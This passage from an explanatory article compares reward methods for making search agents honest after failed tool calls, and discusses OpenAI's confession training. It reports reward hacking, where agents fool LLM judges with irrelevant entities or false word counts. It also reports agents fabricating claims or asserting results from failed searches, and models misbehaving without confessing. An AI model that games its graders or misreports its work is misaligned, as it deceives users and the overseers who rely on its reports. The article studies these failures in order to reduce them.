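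If the agent called a result helpful, the training software then replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the agent if its probability of saying "helpful" drops. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the software inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent if that probability rises. GPT-4o-mini also scores how well the cited passages support the final answer. This score counts heavily at first, but as the agent improves, the reward depends less on it and more on correctness.

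On seven question sets, the resulting 7-billion-parameter agent scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than an agent with the same tools and an ordinary reward. It had also learned from GPT-5 demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards, but a copy trained only on the demonstrations did much worse.

Ma and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a failed call, replacing the text of tool results with the single word "content". The ordinary agent wrote that it had found the information. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and said it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe the contrast as consistent but give no rates.

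In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) check the final response against a list of facts. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single statements, such as "the singer behind Curious was born in this city". A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then counts the statements that pass three checks: the response names the people and places involved, the web pages it cites support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The share that passes is the citation-aware rubric reward, or CaRR.

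Their training algorithm, C-GRPO, adds this score only to rollouts with a correct answer, which receive 0.7 for being correct and up to 0.3 for their evidence. Compared with GRPO that rewards only correctness, C-GRPO raised average accuracy on four web research benchmarks by 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. With a longer context at test time, the gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points.

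C-GRPO also improved the evidence behind correct answers. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter versions answered correctly, the model satisfied an average of 4.5 of about ten statements before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after ordinary GRPO and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the outcome, had made correct answers slightly less well supported, which fits the rise in fabricated claims that MedAgent-R1 showed under a similar reward.

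In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) present VERITAS, a method that adds a reward to Search-R1 for reasoning that reflects the search results. To check the reasoning, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 24,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model reads each search result and the reasoning that follows, and flags reasoning that ignores, contradicts or goes beyond the result. An optional second reward depends on whether the final answer appears in the last block of reasoning.

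With the first reward alone, average exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of reasoning that the checker accepted rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. The second gain is weaker evidence because the same checker supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

### How the checks would treat a fallback message

None of the three teams tested a fallback message like the one in the perfume example, but we can work out roughly what would happen from their scoring rules. The table covers two false answers an agent might give after receiving that message.

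| Method | "The sources don't say where she was born," citing the message | "My search confirms McComb, Mississippi" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use | The ID is valid and the text supports the answer, so only the correctness score counts against it | The judge should find no support, but the correctness score rewards it |
| C-GRPO | Earns 0 as a wrong answer, the same as an honest failure | Loses the evidence bonus but keeps 0.7 |
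| VERITAS | The checker should accept the reasoning, though exact match gives 0 | The checker should object, at a cost of 0.05 against a full point for the right answer |

All three methods can detect an answer from memory, but none would detect that the fallback message came from a failed call, because they compare the agent's words with the returned text and treat that text as a real result. Proof-of-Use could even strengthen the agent's trust in the message, since it rewards the agent for calling the message helpful and then changing its mind when the software swaps in unrelated text.

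The rewards for right answers also remain large enough to encourage guessing. Suppose that under C-GRPO the lucky guess in the four-rollout example earns 0.7 and the other three rollouts earn 0. After GRPO's rescaling, the guess's advantage is +1.73, the same as before. The evidence bonus makes a difference only if another rollout in the group reaches the right answer with better support.

The simplest repair is to pass the logged status of each call to the checker. In Proof-of-Use, the software could give IDs only to results from successful calls, and the code would then reject any citation of a fallback message. A VERITAS checker could receive the note "this call failed" with the text. Neither change by itself would reward the agent for admitting that the search failed, so the developer would still need to penalize wrong answers or reward abstaining.

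### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and scores honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer when a system message asks for one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for honesty and completeness, and admitting a fault can't lower the answer's score.

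Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This rate includes cases where the model behaved well in the total, so the model must have failed to confess in a higher share of the cases where it misbehaved.

Neither this post nor *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the team, mentions a test in which a tool failed. The tests did include hallucination, and confessions could plausibly be used for failed searches, but that use has not been demonstrated.

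The method would probably work best when the agent had noticed the failure. An agent that recognised the timeout and still wrote "my search confirms McComb" could confess to this and cite the error message as proof. Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. An agent that mistook the fallback message for a finding would be confused, and might sincerely report that it had followed every instruction.

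Confessions also don't remove the incentive to guess. In the four-rollout example, the lucky guess would keep its advantage of +1.73, and the model could earn a second reward for reporting that the search had failed. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. Users of a search agent benefit only if the software displays the confession or acts on it, for instance by withholding the answer.

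Developers could use the same kind of separate score for a search agent. They could grade the messages it writes after tool calls on accuracy alone, using the tool log, and keep that grade out of the reward for the final answer. OpenAI's judge had to assess confessions without knowing for certain what the model had done wrong, whereas the log would at least show whether each call had succeeded.

### Judges that agents can fool

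Most of these rewards depend on a language model's judgement, and an agent in training may learn to score well without doing what the developer wants. Zhang, Lv and colleagues saw this when they stopped requiring the supported statements to connect to the answer. The agent earned points by naming people and places that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer, and accuracy fell on all four benchmarks.

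The VERITAS team had a similar problem when they applied their reward from the first step. The checker accepted 76.6% of the reasoning, but only 43.3% of the answers were exact matches. They now train on correctness alone for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions) and then phase in their reward. This lowers the faithfulness scores but produces better answers.

Both teams compared their judges with people on small samples. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched human verdicts on 95.1% of 164 statements from ten rollouts. The VERITAS checker agreed with one of its developers on 91 of 100 examples. These are good results for ordinary rollouts, but reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards outputs the judge misjudges, so agreement measured before training may not last.

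OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge is more encouraging. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues suggest that an honest confession is easier to write and to verify than a convincing lie. That should hold for a failed search if the judge can see the error, but perhaps not if the judge sees only a fallback message that reads like a summary.

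Code is harder to fool than a judge, but it also makes mistakes, and penalties make those mistakes more harmful. With a λ of 4, Search-R1 would have lost 4 points for its defensible answer "Weezer" instead of earning 0. A developer should correct the list of accepted answers before raising the penalty, or the agent will learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

A strict three-way score also has no category for the answer that may help the user most: "My search failed, but from memory I think it was McComb, Mississippi." This is honest, but exact match would reject it for the extra words. The agent could instead fill in separate fields for the answer and its source, and lose points for naming the wrong source. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method, which trains a model to state its probability of being right and to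 abstain below a risk threshold that the user sets.

### What reliability costs

Rewarding honesty can make an agent less capable. In *The Reasoning Trap*, the training that reduced invented tool calls also lowered performance on tool-use tasks. Every AWA-RL setting in the table also has lower accuracy than the agent that almost never abstains.

The evidence rewards in Proof-of-Use, C-GRPO and VERITAS don't show this trade-off. All three raised accuracy, probably because checking evidence also helps an agent find right answers. The loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from abstention, since an agent that abstains gives up the guesses that would have been right. After a failed call, those guesses are of little use to the user, who can't tell them from the wrong ones.

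Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds 1 to an agent's score and a wrong one subtracts λ, the AWA-RL results imply that the γ = 0.2 agent is more useful than the ordinary one whenever λ is above about 0.15. Above about 0.6, the more cautious γ = 1 agent is more useful than either, despite its lower RA-F1. At a λ of 3, the agent with a fixed abstention reward of 0.8 scores higher than both AWA-RL agents, although it has the lowest RA-F1 in the table. RA-F1 has no adjustable penalty for errors, so a developer can't use it to choose the right setting for an agent that looks up drug doses or one that suggests films. The developer has to choose λ for the intended use, then compare agents by that score on questions where the search has failed.
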